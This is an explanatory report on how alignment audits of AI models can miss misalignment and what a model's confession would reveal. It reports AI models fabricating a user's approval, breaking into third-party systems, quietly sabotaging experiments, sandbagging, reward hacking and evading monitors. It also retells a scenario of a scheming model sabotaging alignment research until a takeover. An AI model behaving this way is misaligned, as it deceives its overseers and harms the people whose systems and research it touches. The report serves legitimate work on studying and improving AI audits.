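# What a confessed misaligned AI model reveals about the alignment audits it passed

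## Alignment audits and the case of a model that confesses after passing them

An alignment audit is an investigation, usually before release, of whether an AI model has harmful goals or tendencies. A capability test measures what the model is able to do. Developers need both because they do not program a large language model's behaviour line by line. They train it, first on a vast amount of text and then with feedback that rewards some answers and actions over others. This produces billions of numerical parameters that nobody can read as a list of aims. Researchers call a model misaligned if training has given it goals or habits that its developer did not intend and would object to.

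An alignment audit is harder to get right than a capability test. In an account of its tests on three Anthropic models, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that a capability test has to establish that a model can do something, while an alignment test has to establish whether the model will misbehave when it gets the chance. A model can show that it writes good code by writing some, but one that would sabotage a safety experiment may show no sign of it until it has the opportunity, and perhaps not even then if it suspects that people are watching.

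Suppose a model goes through such an audit and the developer reports no serious misalignment (a clean result). The model later states that it has goals its developer did not intend and would object to (a confession). If evidence beyond the model's own word supports the confession, the misalignment is confirmed, and the developer knows for certain that one of its clean results was wrong.

### What a pre-release audit consists of

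Developers publish their findings in a system card, a long document that accompanies a release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is a detailed recent example. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

Most of the testing, by volume, is an automated audit. An auditing agent, itself an AI model, takes a short description of a situation from a list of about 2,100, most of them written by people, and plays it out with the model under test. The agent can write the tested model's instructions, act as its user, invent tools and their results, insert words into the model's earlier turns, and rewind to try a different approach. In some sessions the tested model operates a real but isolated computer, occasionally with copies of Anthropic's own code on it.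 A judge model then scores the exchange on several dozen dimensions, from flattery to willingness to help another AI tamper with safeguards. Anthropic ran about 4,100 of these sessions on Mythos 5.1, many of them containing several separate conversations. The scores depend heavily on the mix of scenarios, so Anthropic uses them mainly to compare models. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour and better than its predecessor, Mythos 5.

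The assessment produced tens of thousands of targeted transcripts. Experts read hundreds of them by hand, and models helped review more. Human reading still matters more than its small share suggests. While Mythos 5.1 was in training, manual review showed that some practice tasks presented a login screen without giving the model a password, and so rewarded it for guessing one. When Anthropic built a test for this habit, every Claude model in the comparison tried to guess credentials in every run.

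Anthropic also studies the model's internals, the numerical activity that produces its words, for states that the words don't mention. One is test recognition, a model's ability to notice that someone is evaluating it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator goes through each audit transcript with tools for reading internal activity, and a judge then scores from 1 to 10 how firmly a state connects to something the model did. For test recognition, 35% of Mythos 5.1's transcripts scored 6 or higher, the range in which the recognition shaped a concrete choice. The share rose to 43% for Mythos 5.2, released in November. Anthropic's account, cheema notes, does not estimate how the recognition changed behaviour, or in which direction. That is a serious gap for anyone deciding how far to trust a clean audit result.

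Red-teaming means attacking a model on purpose to bring out bad behaviour. The automated audit includes some red-teaming, in which the auditing agent may claim authority it does not have. The security firm Gray Swan also supplied attacks that hide hostile instructions in material the model reads while it works, and an attacker with fifteen tries had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1. That figure measures how easily strangers can hijack the model, not whether it has aims of its own. Tests of concealment, in which the model has to complete a covert side task without being caught by a monitoring system, are more relevant to its aims. In one such test, LinuxArena, Mythos 5.1 succeeded undetected in 22% of attempts without a chain of thought (written reasoning before it acts) and in 13.9% with one. A model that is bad at hiding things is unlikely to be hiding a grand plan, so a rise in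 these rates makes the rest of the audit slightly weaker evidence that the model is aligned.

Outside testers supply the last part, though they often get less time and a narrower task than a reader might expect. For Mythos 5.1, the evaluation organisation METR had ten business days of access and tested the model's ability to automate AI research, not its alignment. Another partner, unnamed by Anthropic, found that in one of thousands of trials the model had used a flaw in the test environment to read files it should not have reached. The partner then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing unnoticed. Anthropic writes that outside evaluators, not its own evaluations, caught both this mild case and the more serious cybersecurity incidents of 2026. In those incidents, Anthropic says, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems.

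### What it means to pass

The audit informs a written judgement rather than producing a pass or fail. For Mythos 5.1, the judgement was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is "low rather than very low". Anthropic had already raised the rating from "very low" in August because of the cybersecurity incidents, not because of anything the audit found in the model, though at the time it maintained that its arguments probably still supported "very low".

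A model can get a clean result in this sense and still have many faults. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of the model, it found a case in which the model needed the user's explicit approval for a deletion and made up a quotation from the user. Such cases were less than 0.01% of the completions that Anthropic monitored, and Anthropic read them as overeager attempts to finish the task. Outside evaluators' verdicts are similarly limited. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research when they worked as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, and reported "no confirmed instances of research sabotage". The word "confirmed" rightly leaves open the possibility of sabotage that the tests did not establish.

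Anthropic also says that its automated audit thinly covers very long tasks, situations with several AI agents, languages other than English, and tasks that the model cannot complete without breaking out of its sandbox. It had Mythos 5 review a draft of the assessment, and the review included an objection that the list omitted some gaps, including rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic answered that some behaviours are so rare that no feasible number of investigations could characterise them, and called this an inherent limit of behavioural testing. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who reviews these cards as they appear, is blunter about how the evidence becomes a risk rating. He calls the marginal assessments "a function of vibes", though he thinks most of the resulting decisions are good and tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk of the November model is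 still low.

Later decisions then rest on the written judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely in the models it covers. Of the four sub-claims supporting this, one relies on the alignment assessment of those models and another on experience with earlier Anthropic models, which in practice means that nobody found such misalignment in those earlier models. When Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model kept the risk at "low" by reference to the August report. A confirmed confession from an earlier model would therefore weaken two of the four sub-claims, and with them the risk assessment of models that had not confessed.

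In the audit of Mythos 5.1, the older Mythos 5 served as one of the two auditing agents, as the judge, and as the reviewer of the written assessment. If Mythos 5 confessed to being misaligned, Anthropic would also have to ask whether Mythos 5 had scored its successor honestly.

### How a confession could come about

A model with hidden aims has no obvious reason to reveal them, since the developer would probably retrain it or stop using it. *Making deals with early schemers*, a 2025 proposal from the AI safety group Redwood Research, suggests that developers give misaligned models that are not yet powerful a reason to do so by offering them compensation. A schemer here is a model that strategically hides its misalignment to protect or advance its own aims.

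The proposal opens with a story set in March 2028. An AI company has automated software engineering with a model named CoCo-Q. The model is scheming, but the safety team cannot tell because methods for reading its internals have worked less well than hoped. CoCo-Q mostly does its work, but it sabotages alignment research a little where nobody can easily check. It never attempts a takeover because it rates its chances as poor. Without a major incident, people who want to slow down persuade nobody. In December the company deploys CoCo-R, a more capable and equally misaligned successor, which eventually leads to an AI takeover. The company never learns that CoCo-Q was misaligned. Redwood Research thinks a deal with CoCo-Q could have prevented the second deployment.

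In outline, the developer would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the model's interests, since an AI cannot itself enforce a contract. In return, the model would demonstrate how it is misaligned, stop its sabotage and report the security holes it knows of. The model could direct part of the money once the developer had verified some of its cooperation, but most would be held back until better tools make it possible to determine whether the model kept its side of the deal.

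A schemer may accept an offer because it has little chance of gaining control on its own. Redwood Research calls a model "early" if it has at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such a model must also expect that a more capable successor will soon replace it and may well want different things. Let *p* be the model's chance of gaining control on its own, *s* the share of future resources that the developer offers, and *c* the model's confidence that the developer will honor the offer. A model that values resources in proportion to their amount does better by accepting whenever *c* × *s* is greater than *p*. If *p* is 0.5% and *c* is one half, any share above 1% is enough. A model with modest wants, such as one that cares about its own well-being or animal welfare, would accept far less.

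The weak term in that inequality is *c*. The model has to reveal itself before it can collect payment, it will by default forget the negotiation while the humans remember it, and it may know that developers sometimes train models on invented facts. Redwood Research considers credible commitment the central bottleneck and is tentatively optimistic that developers can overcome it, for instance by paying promptly when a model can immediately prove its case.

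A comment under the proposal suggests that whether a model accepts the offer could be evidence of whether it was scheming, and that researchers could then study in a test setting which training methods make scheming less likely. The comment also notes that a model might be unable to prove its misalignment to sceptics, and recommends paying something for the admission and more for the proof. Acceptance alone is weak evidence, because a harmless model might also take the money, or agree for no particular reason. *Making deals with AIs* describes an early, small-scale test in which models could report their own misalignment for a share of a $100 prize pool, divided according to how valuable the information seemed.

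As of early December 2026, no released model is publicly known to have confessed to misaligned goals and had its confession confirmed by other evidence. The closest case in the news is in *'Be transparent only if asked'* (Garfinkle, 2026), which reported on the notes that OpenAI's agents left behind when they went rogue. Such notes can be damning, but leaving them is not the same as confessing. Lessons about missed misalignment therefore have to come from model organisms, which researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw so that they can test detection methods on them, and from real models whose misbehaviour came to light after testing.

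### Misses and false alarms

Errors in alignment audits can be classified with the standard method medicine and engineering use for test errors, based on whether the model is misaligned and whether the audit flags it.

| | Audit flags the model | Audit comes back clean |
|---|---|---|
| **Model is misaligned** | Correct detection | Miss (false negative) |
| **Model is aligned** | False alarm (false positive) | Correct clearance |

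Sensitivity is the share of misaligned models that an audit catches, and the miss rate is the share it doesn't. If researchers build 40 model organisms and an audit flags 30 of them, its sensitivity is 75% and its miss rate is 25%. High sensitivity alone doesn't make an audit good, since an audit that flagged every model would score 100% and be useless. The results also depend on where auditors draw the line between a fault and serious misalignment. A stricter reading of the invented quotation described above would produce fewer misses and more false alarms.

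The miss rate is easy to confuse with the share of clean results that are wrong, which also depends on how common misalignment is. If an audit with a 25% miss rate and no false alarms tests 100 models, 4 of which are misaligned, it misses 1, and about 1% of its 97 clean results are wrong. If 40 are misaligned, it misses 10, and about 14% of its 70 clean results are wrong.

Developers ordinarily see only a model's audit result, which is its column in the table. The row, which is whether the model is actually aligned, stays hidden. Clean results from twenty successive releases could come from twenty aligned models, or from twenty misaligned ones and an audit that cannot detect the problem, and more clean results do little to distinguish these cases. The people who build model organisms know the row in advance. A confirmed confession reveals the row for a real model that nobody built as a test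 case, and places that model in the upper right-hand cell.

A single misaligned model that passed an audit leaves open how often audits of this kind miss misalignment, why this one did, and how much less a clean result should now count as evidence about the developer's other models.

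## When a confession can serve as ground truth

A developer learns something about its audits from a confession only if an audit was wrong, and the model's words alone do not establish that. Suppose a model tells its developer that it has been holding back on safety research to avoid retraining. The confession is true if the model has been holding back, whether or not anyone can prove it, and logs of experiments that the model spoiled could confirm it. Even then, the audit may not have been wrong, because the model may have started holding back after the audit, or the audit may not have been designed to detect this behavior.

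To get from "the model confessed" to "the audit missed it", a developer needs four premises:

1. The confession is true.
2. The checkpoint that the developer audited already had the trait, under prompts comparable to those that brought out the confession.
3. The trait is of a kind that the audit claimed to look for.
4. The developer recorded the clean result before the confession and has not reinterpreted it since.

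Small doubts about the premises add up. A developer that is 90% sure of each of the four, assuming the earlier ones hold, should be only about 66% sure that the audit missed something.

### Is the confession true?

A model that expects to be paid for confessing has a reason to confess whether or not it is scheming. Redwood Research, which proposed paying early schemers to come forward, expects that some models will accept a deal they cannot keep or do not need. One might have a persona, a character it slips into, that schemes in some contexts while another of its personas only chases rewards. A broadly aligned model might have a persona that considers it unjust not to pay AIs. Redwood Research would probably pay only when the scheming is real. That requires evidence beyond the confession, so the confession serves as a lead to investigate.

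Models also confess falsely when nobody offers them anything. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) put 22 yes/no questions about hidden objectives to Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta that nobody had trained to have one. It made false admissions on four of them, including that it had a hidden objective and a goal it was not meant to disclose. The researchers also put the questions to a version of Llama that others had trained to exploit flaws in the automated scoring of its answers. This version admitted to a "hidden objective" but denied having a "secret objective". It wrongly answered no to eight of the eleven questions where the right answer was yes, and it falsely claimed to have a secret plan to take over the world. Someone who believed that claim would have correctly concluded that the model was misaligned but misunderstood how.

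False confession rates differ a lot between models. Asked about four specific traits that it did not have, such as inventing academic citations, Llama 3.3 70B claimed them in 17.5% to 20% of its answers. Two newer Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, did so in 0% to 2.5%. The difference matters because most models a developer questions may well be aligned. Suppose that 10% of models are misaligned and that 30% of those confess when asked. If 2.5% of the aligned models also confess, about 57% of the confessions come from misaligned models. If 20% of the aligned models confess, the figure drops to about 14%. (The published rates are shares of questions and not of models, so this only illustrates the scale of the effect.)

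Some experiments find that models' descriptions of themselves follow their behaviour. They rely on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly much more widely. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, trained three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code. They collected ten answers from each model to each of 320 provocative prompts and scored the most harmful one. Separately, they had the models rate themselves in several formats. On a scale from 0 to 1, average harmfulness rose from 0.07 to 0.71 after the trivia training and to 0.39 after the code training. Self-ratings rose from near zero to 0.62 and 0.36. Across 15 models, the rank correlation between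 harmfulness and self-rating was 0.79.

The models' self-ratings matched their behaviour less well after the researchers tried to repair the models with correct answers. The trivia models' average harmfulness fell only to 0.43, while their self-ratings fell to 0.14. The largest model recovered well, but the two smaller ones kept much of their harmful behaviour and stopped reporting it. A developer relying on the self-ratings would have thought the repair had worked.

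Whether a misaligned model confesses also depends on its training data. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained a Qwen model on six kinds of bad examples and asked each resulting model whether a description of an aligned AI or a misaligned one fitted it better. After training on bad financial, medical or extreme-sports advice, the models chose the misaligned description 96% to 100% of the time. After training on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice, they chose the aligned description every time, although they gave at least one harmful answer in ten tries to 65% to 97% of the test prompts.

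Weckauff and colleagues suggest that a model that has picked up a malicious persona can call itself misaligned because a malicious character would say so, without any access to its own workings. In a preliminary look at the models' internals, the patterns associated with harmful behaviour were almost unrelated to those associated with self-assessment. Developers should therefore be cautious even about true confessions, because one produced this way could be right that something is wrong and still invent details such as what the model wants and when it would act.

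Self-knowledge looks even weaker outside these specially trained models. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, had 12 models predict how often they would misbehave or make mistakes in situations from nine existing evaluations. When the models saw only a description of each situation, their predictions had almost no correlation with their behaviour (+0.04, where 1 would be perfect). Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to +0.24, but asking them to predict the behaviour of "capable AI agents in general" instead did about as well (+0.28). Asking models about themselves mainly made the answers more flattering. They predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic AI agent. A model's denial is therefore very weak evidence. A confession is somewhat stronger evidence because it goes against the usual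 bias, provided that leading questions or a reward did not prompt it.

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tested whether training could make models more forthcoming. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which the model answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then truthfully said whether its answer was right. They then gave it long tasks with a secret second objective, such as sharing a user's location with an outside address, that it was told to keep confidential. Without the training, the model always denied having a secret objective. With it, the model admitted the objective almost every time and made false admissions in at most 1% of cases. The score that combines missed and false admissions rose from 0 to 0.98 out of 1. Follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task.

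The secret objective, however, was written in the model's instructions, so the model only had to report what it could read there. A goal acquired in training is not written down anywhere. Li and colleagues also found that the model's admissions reflected what it had been told to do, whether or not it had succeeded. Their method makes a model more willing to disclose what it knows, but the experiment did not test whether a model knows the goals it acquired in training.

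OpenAI has trained models to produce a confession as a second output after a task, listing the instructions they should have followed and reporting whether they did. The model earns reward for an honest report, and admitting a violation does not reduce its reward for the original answer. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, a follow-up to their paper on the method, that a true admission is usually easier to produce and to check than a convincing lie. In one experiment, they trained a model with a weak judge that was bad at counting words, and the model learned to fool the judge by writing false word counts after its sentences. Its confessions, graded by the same judge, still became almost 100% accurate about the failures.

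In the follow-up, confessions got better on most tests after training but apparently worse on one for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. In most of the failures, the model admitted to giving wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay under a score that would have blocked its deployment. Barak and colleagues regard these as borderline cases, but the missing motive is what matters for an alignment audit, since wrong answers alone could be honest mistakes. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may confess honestly to what people ask about and not to what nobody thought to ask.

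### Did the audited checkpoint have the trait?

An audit examines one saved version of a model, and developers often continue training after saving it. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), researchers trained several models to write insecure code and tested each saved checkpoint for wider misalignment. In the seven runs that produced it, the models had on average learned 93% of the coding task before the misalignment appeared. In one run with DeepSeek-V3.1, the last safe checkpoint came at step 8 of 40. An audit at step 8 would have correctly found no misalignment. If the model confessed at step 40, it would need a new audit, but the confession would not show that the first one was wrong.

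Something similar may happen during the large-scale reinforcement learning used to build capable models, in which a grader rewards successful attempts at tasks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compared an early and a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The researchers trained some copies on invented documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and other copies on documents saying the reverse. They then measured how often each copy broke an explicit promise of honesty to finish a coding task. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when trained on documents saying the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded honesty. The researchers see some evidence that this dependence on the grader developed during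 training.

A confession can also come from a persona that appears only in some contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on a mix of harmful and harmless examples, or on harmful examples followed by examples of a helpful, honest assistant. Some of these models passed standard safety evaluations but misbehaved when a prompt contained cues from the harmful training. Whether a clean audit of such a model counts as a miss depends on the cue. If ordinary users could supply it, the audited model had the trait and the audit should have looked for it. If the model turned malicious only after a long conversation that invited it to play a villain, the conversation may have produced both the trait and the confession.

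Confessions can be out of date as well. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour to improve their self-predictions. The training also changed the models' behaviour, so they partly described how they had behaved beforehand. If a model confesses to a trait that training removed before the audit, the audit's clean result was correct.

The developer should keep the audited checkpoint and run it on the prompts that produced the confession. Asking the old checkpoint whether it has the trait is not enough, for the reasons above, so the developer should also test whether it behaves as the newer version described. The developer should run these tests before using the confession in any training. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that an ordinary GPT-4.1 became misaligned after being trained on statements that a misaligned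 version had made about itself. Similar statements from the ordinary version did not have this effect. Redwood Research's plan for deals includes training the model on documents about the deal so that it remembers the terms. If those documents repeat the confession in detail, the developer could create the trait whose origin it is trying to date.

### Was the audit looking for it?

A confession can be true and still provide no information about an alignment audit, as a 2025 tournament shows. The organisers offered models a share of $100 for reporting their own misalignment and gave each model the same prompt five times. In it they asked whether the model was misaligned, what evidence would convince an expert, and how it would like to spend its share. They added that evidence of scheming would earn more.

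Most of the models answered that they were not misaligned, and only two, both from Google, said that they were. In one of its five runs, Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that people could prompt it to produce biased content. Gemini 2.5 Pro said it was misaligned in all five of its runs, reporting that it made things up, that it could write propaganda, and that following users' requests could conflict with the wider interests of society. It also described its wish to win the bounty as a subtle form of scheming, which was the kind of evidence the prompt had promised to reward. The organisers accepted all six reports as valid but relatively minor, and split the money equally between them.

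These are ordinary faults of language models, and developers publish measurements of them. Several other models mentioned similar faults without counting them as misalignment. Claude Opus 4, for instance, described its own as imperfections. The models may differ in what they learned the word "misaligned" to mean, rather than in their goals. Gemini 2.0 Flash asked for its share to go towards testing it for bias, and the organisers ran a standard test of stereotyping on it. It scored 68, where 50 would mean no bias. So the confession was true and independent evidence supported it, but it revealed nothing that an audit for hidden goals should have caught.

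The same goes for many admissions of rule-breaking. In one of OpenAI's examples, a model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and it correctly confessed that it had failed. A developer should therefore compare a confession with the behaviours the audit tested for and with the audit's acknowledged gaps. Anthropic says its automated audit covers very long tasks thinly, so misbehaviour found only in those tasks would not contradict the audit's own findings. It could still contradict the written judgement about the model's overall risk, which applies to long tasks too. A developer investigating a confession should say whether it believes the findings or the judgement was wrong.

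### Has the clean result stayed the same?

People who know that a model has confessed will reread its old transcripts differently. A remark that looked like a clumsy joke before release may now look like a warning, and a reviewer may conclude that the audit caught the problem after all. Others may decide that the audit never cleared the model, since its report only described the risk as low. Either reading can lead people to stop counting the audit as a miss, without any new evidence about how well it worked.

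Numerical results can shift too. Cooney and colleagues re-implemented a lie detector that reads a model's internals. Its developers had reported that it caught at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest answers. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set the detector's threshold differently from the published description, and when they corrected this, the catch rate on one set of lies fell from 96% to 73.2%. The correction was justified, but an auditor who adjusted a threshold after a confession could just as easily change a clean result into a flag, or the reverse.

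Developers can guard against this by saving dated copies of the transcripts, scores, thresholds and written verdict before release. If they later want the transcripts reviewed again, they could mix them with transcripts from other models and not tell the reviewers which model confessed. If the reviewers flag the confessed model's transcripts no more often than the others, they have found no sign that the original auditors overlooked something obvious.

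### What would confirm a confession

A confession is confirmed most directly when it predicts behaviour that the developer can observe. In one case that Anthropic describes, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was working as a research agent in a simulated AI laboratory and objected to an experiment. It replaced the numbers the experiment depended on with zeros, let the run appear successful, and disclosed the change only when someone asked it directly. The developer can check this confession without trusting the model by looking for the zeros in the altered files.

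A confession about goals is harder to check than one about a single act. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) illustrates this with a dog that whines to go out when it only wants to play. The dog may be trying to give its owner a false belief, or it may simply have learned that whining opens the door. One way to tell is to see what the dog does when its owner is plainly sceptical. The paper recommends similar tests for models, in which researchers change what a model believes about its situation and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly. If a model says that it underperforms on tests to avoid being held back from release, the developer can tell it that a low score will delay the release and see whether its scores go up. The o3 experiment above similarly changed what the model believed about its grader.

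The tests should run in new sessions with no mention of the confession, or the model may act out the part it has described. They should also run many times, because a single harmless answer proves little. Weckauff and colleagues found that all their models looked more harmful when they counted the worst of ten answers than when they took only one.

Evidence from a model's internals would help most when the model can control its behaviour well enough to pass any test, but current methods can't establish on their own whether a confession is true. Cooney and colleagues built 13 model organisms that mentioned their hidden behaviour in their chain of thought but denied it in their answers, and tried four lie detectors on them. Three of the detectors used internal activity or the probabilities the model gave to possible answers. On ordinary models instructed to lie, these three had median scores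 of 0.81 to 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. On the model organisms, their scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. The fourth detector, an AI judge that read the chain of thought, scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected model organisms whose reasoning revealed the lie. An internal signal that agrees with a confession is therefore modest support for it, and the lack of such a signal is only weak evidence against it.

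The third kind of confirmation is a cause in training. The practice tasks that rewarded Mythos 5.1 for guessing passwords are a possible example. If a developer finds a similar cause for a confessed trait, it can train one small model with the suspect data and another without it, then see whether only the first develops the trait. It can also test checkpoints to find when the trait first appeared, and so whether the audited version had it. Such a cause would be difficult for the model to invent, and finding one would make the confession nearly unnecessary as evidence.

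### How an unreliable standard distorts the miss rate

Medical researchers measure how often a scan misses tumours by comparing it with a procedure they trust more, such as a biopsy. They treat the biopsy results as the truth, or "reference standard", so errors in those results can make the scan look better or worse than it is. Confessions would be a reference standard for alignment audits, and the evidence above suggests they would be a rather unreliable one.

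Suppose 40 of 200 models are misaligned. The audit catches 30 of them and clears the other 10, so its true miss rate is 25%. It also clears all 160 aligned models. Someone who does not know which models are misaligned uses confessions to identify them.

| Who confesses | Models counted as misaligned | Of these, cleared by the audit | Apparent miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 misaligned models and nobody else | 40 | 10 | 25% |
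| All 40, plus 8 aligned models | 48 | 18 | 38% |
| 27 of the 30 caught models and 3 of the 10 missed ones | 30 | 3 | 10% |
| The same 30, plus the 8 aligned models | 38 | 11 | 29% |

False confessions make the audit look worse, because every aligned model that confesses after a clean result counts as a miss. Silence from misaligned models can make it look better, but has no effect if the models the audit caught and those it missed are equally likely to confess. If half of each group confesses, for example, the apparent miss rate is still 25%. Equal rates are unlikely, however, because a model that hides its goals well enough to pass an audit will probably also deny them when asked. For this reason, *AuditBench* (2026), a set of model organisms for comparing auditing methods, uses models trained to resist direct questions. It treats models that confess freely as a poor stand-in for concealed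 misalignment and as trivial to detect.

In the last row the two errors nearly cancel, so the result looks accurate even though 8 of the 38 models are innocent and 10 guilty ones are missing. The errors can also combine in other ways. If the persona that leads an aligned model to confess also leads it to misbehave during the audit, flagging that model counts as a detection. If the audit had flagged all 8 aligned models in the second row, the apparent miss rate would have been 21% instead of 38%.

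Wrong labels already affect tests of lie detectors. One dataset counts a model as lying if it answers a question about dangerous knowledge correctly when asked innocently and wrongly when the question is framed as harmful. Cooney and colleagues used an AI model without the usual refusals to check the dataset's answer key. This checker disagreed with the key for 34% of the examples marked as lies and 13% of those marked as honest. If the checker was right, about a third of the supposed lies may not be lies, and even a perfect lie detector would appear to miss them.

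A developer with a single confessed model cannot calculate a rate, but a false confession could still lead it to record a miss that never happened, because the model has already passed the audit. The developer would do better to record the confession with a probability, such as the 66% from the chain of premises, and revise that figure as evidence comes in from the behavioural tests, the model's internals and the search through the training data.

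## How often audits catch misalignment that was planted

Without a confirmed confession, researchers have to estimate how often audits miss misalignment by using model organisms, which are models with a deliberately planted flaw. They give each model to auditors who do not know its flaw and count how often the auditors find it. Published success rates range from 13% to 100%. Much of that variation comes from how the researchers planted the flaw and what they counted as finding it.

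### How a blind auditing game works

In a blind auditing game, a red team trains a flaw into a model and often trains the model to hide it. A blue team then gets the model, a set of tools and a time limit. Depending on the rules, the blue team may talk to the model, read its internal activity or search its training data. The organisers then compare the blue team's conclusions with what the red team did. Some games also include harmless models, which the blue team has to tell apart from the flawed ones.

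The blue team has to be blind because signs of misalignment are much easier to recognise once you know what they point to. After one such game, Taylor, Black and colleagues (*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025) tried several more detection methods on models whose flaws they now knew. Some looked promising, but the researchers warn that this is not strong evidence that the blue team could have won with them.

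Human teams can investigate a model only once, because afterwards they know the answer. They also differ in skill, and Anthropic considers it nearly impossible to recruit enough experts for statistically meaningful results. An AI auditing agent can start from the same blank state hundreds of times, so the larger experiments use agents.

### Naming a flaw that is certainly there

In Anthropic's 2025 game, the model's hidden objective was to exploit the biases of its reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training. It had also learned to conceal that it was doing so. For example, it recommended bottled water too often. *AuditBench* reports that three of four teams found the objective. Because all the teams audited the same model, the result measures how hard this one flaw was to find and is little evidence about other flaws.

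A few months later, Anthropic gave the same challenge to an AI investigator with tools for chat, data analysis and interpretability (reading a model's internals). The agent solved it in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. They had also used this challenge to develop the agents, so these rates may overstate the agents' ability. A different agent, which probes a model through hundreds of conversations at once, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. It also produced many transcripts that only looked suspicious, which a person had to review.

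AuditBench tests many more flaws. Its 14 behaviours include flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety and quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B in four ways, which makes 56 models. They trained the model either on conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour or on 40,000 invented documents describing an AI that had it. They then trained it not to confess, either by having it imitate answers that didn't reveal the behaviour or by a stronger method that also penalised answers that did.

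An investigator agent examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation it submitted up to ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best added tool raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, a second AI model writes varied openings, and the model under investigation continues them as raw text instead of answering a user.

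Those averages combine results that differed widely among the four kinds of model. With the text-completion tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80% of runs on the models that had learned their behaviour from documents. A plausible reason is that a model trained on documents about its own flaw may write another when given an opening. The tool helped much less on models trained on conversations. When those models also had the stronger training against confessing, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve tools made the agent do worse. Averaged over all the tools, success ranged from 51.3% on the easiest kind of model to 22.2% on the hardest. Nobody knows which kind a naturally misaligned model would resemble most, so neither 35.5% nor 58.0% is a good estimate of an audit's real sensitivity.

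Detection also depends on which behaviour was planted. Some models give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treat everyone else normally, so an auditing agent that never claims to work at Anthropic sees normal behaviour. The agent rarely identified this behaviour through ordinary chat. Once it could have the model write the user's side of a conversation, it identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on some of these models, because they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

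The choice of scenarios can also determine what an audit finds. Petri is an open-source auditing agent that resembles the automated part of Anthropic's audits. When the investigator could read summaries of Petri's conversations, its overall success rate fell slightly, to 30.9%. In 41 of 64 runs it spotted a habit of deferring to users who are wrong, up from 17, but it spotted a strong concern for animal welfare in 37, down from 60. Petri's standard scenarios mostly give a model chances to commit high-stakes sabotage, which few of the planted behaviours involve. The investigator also relied too much on the summaries and explored less on its own.

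AuditBench's investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, and it stopped after writing 25,000 tokens (very roughly, 19,000 words). A developer's audit of a new model is far larger, so AuditBench is more useful for comparing tools than for estimating how often a full audit would succeed.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026, *Introspection Adapters*) have since developed an adapter, a small add-on to a model's parameters that makes the model describe what it has learned. They planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of a model and trained one adapter to make every copy report its own. An investigator with the adapter succeeded on AuditBench in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool in their tests. AuditBench now reports 58.0% for its best tool, so the improvement may be small.

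### Flagging a model that might be harmless

Every AuditBench model has a planted flaw, and the agent is told to find it. A real audit has to establish whether the model has a serious flaw at all. There, an auditor can name a behaviour correctly but dismiss it as minor, or conclude that a model is dangerous for the wrong reason. AuditBench failure rates therefore don't measure how often an audit would clear a model with a serious flaw, which is the miss rate that matters to a developer. AuditBench also doesn't measure false alarms. Given an aligned model, the same agent would probably still submit a list of guesses, and the scoring doesn't penalise nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right.

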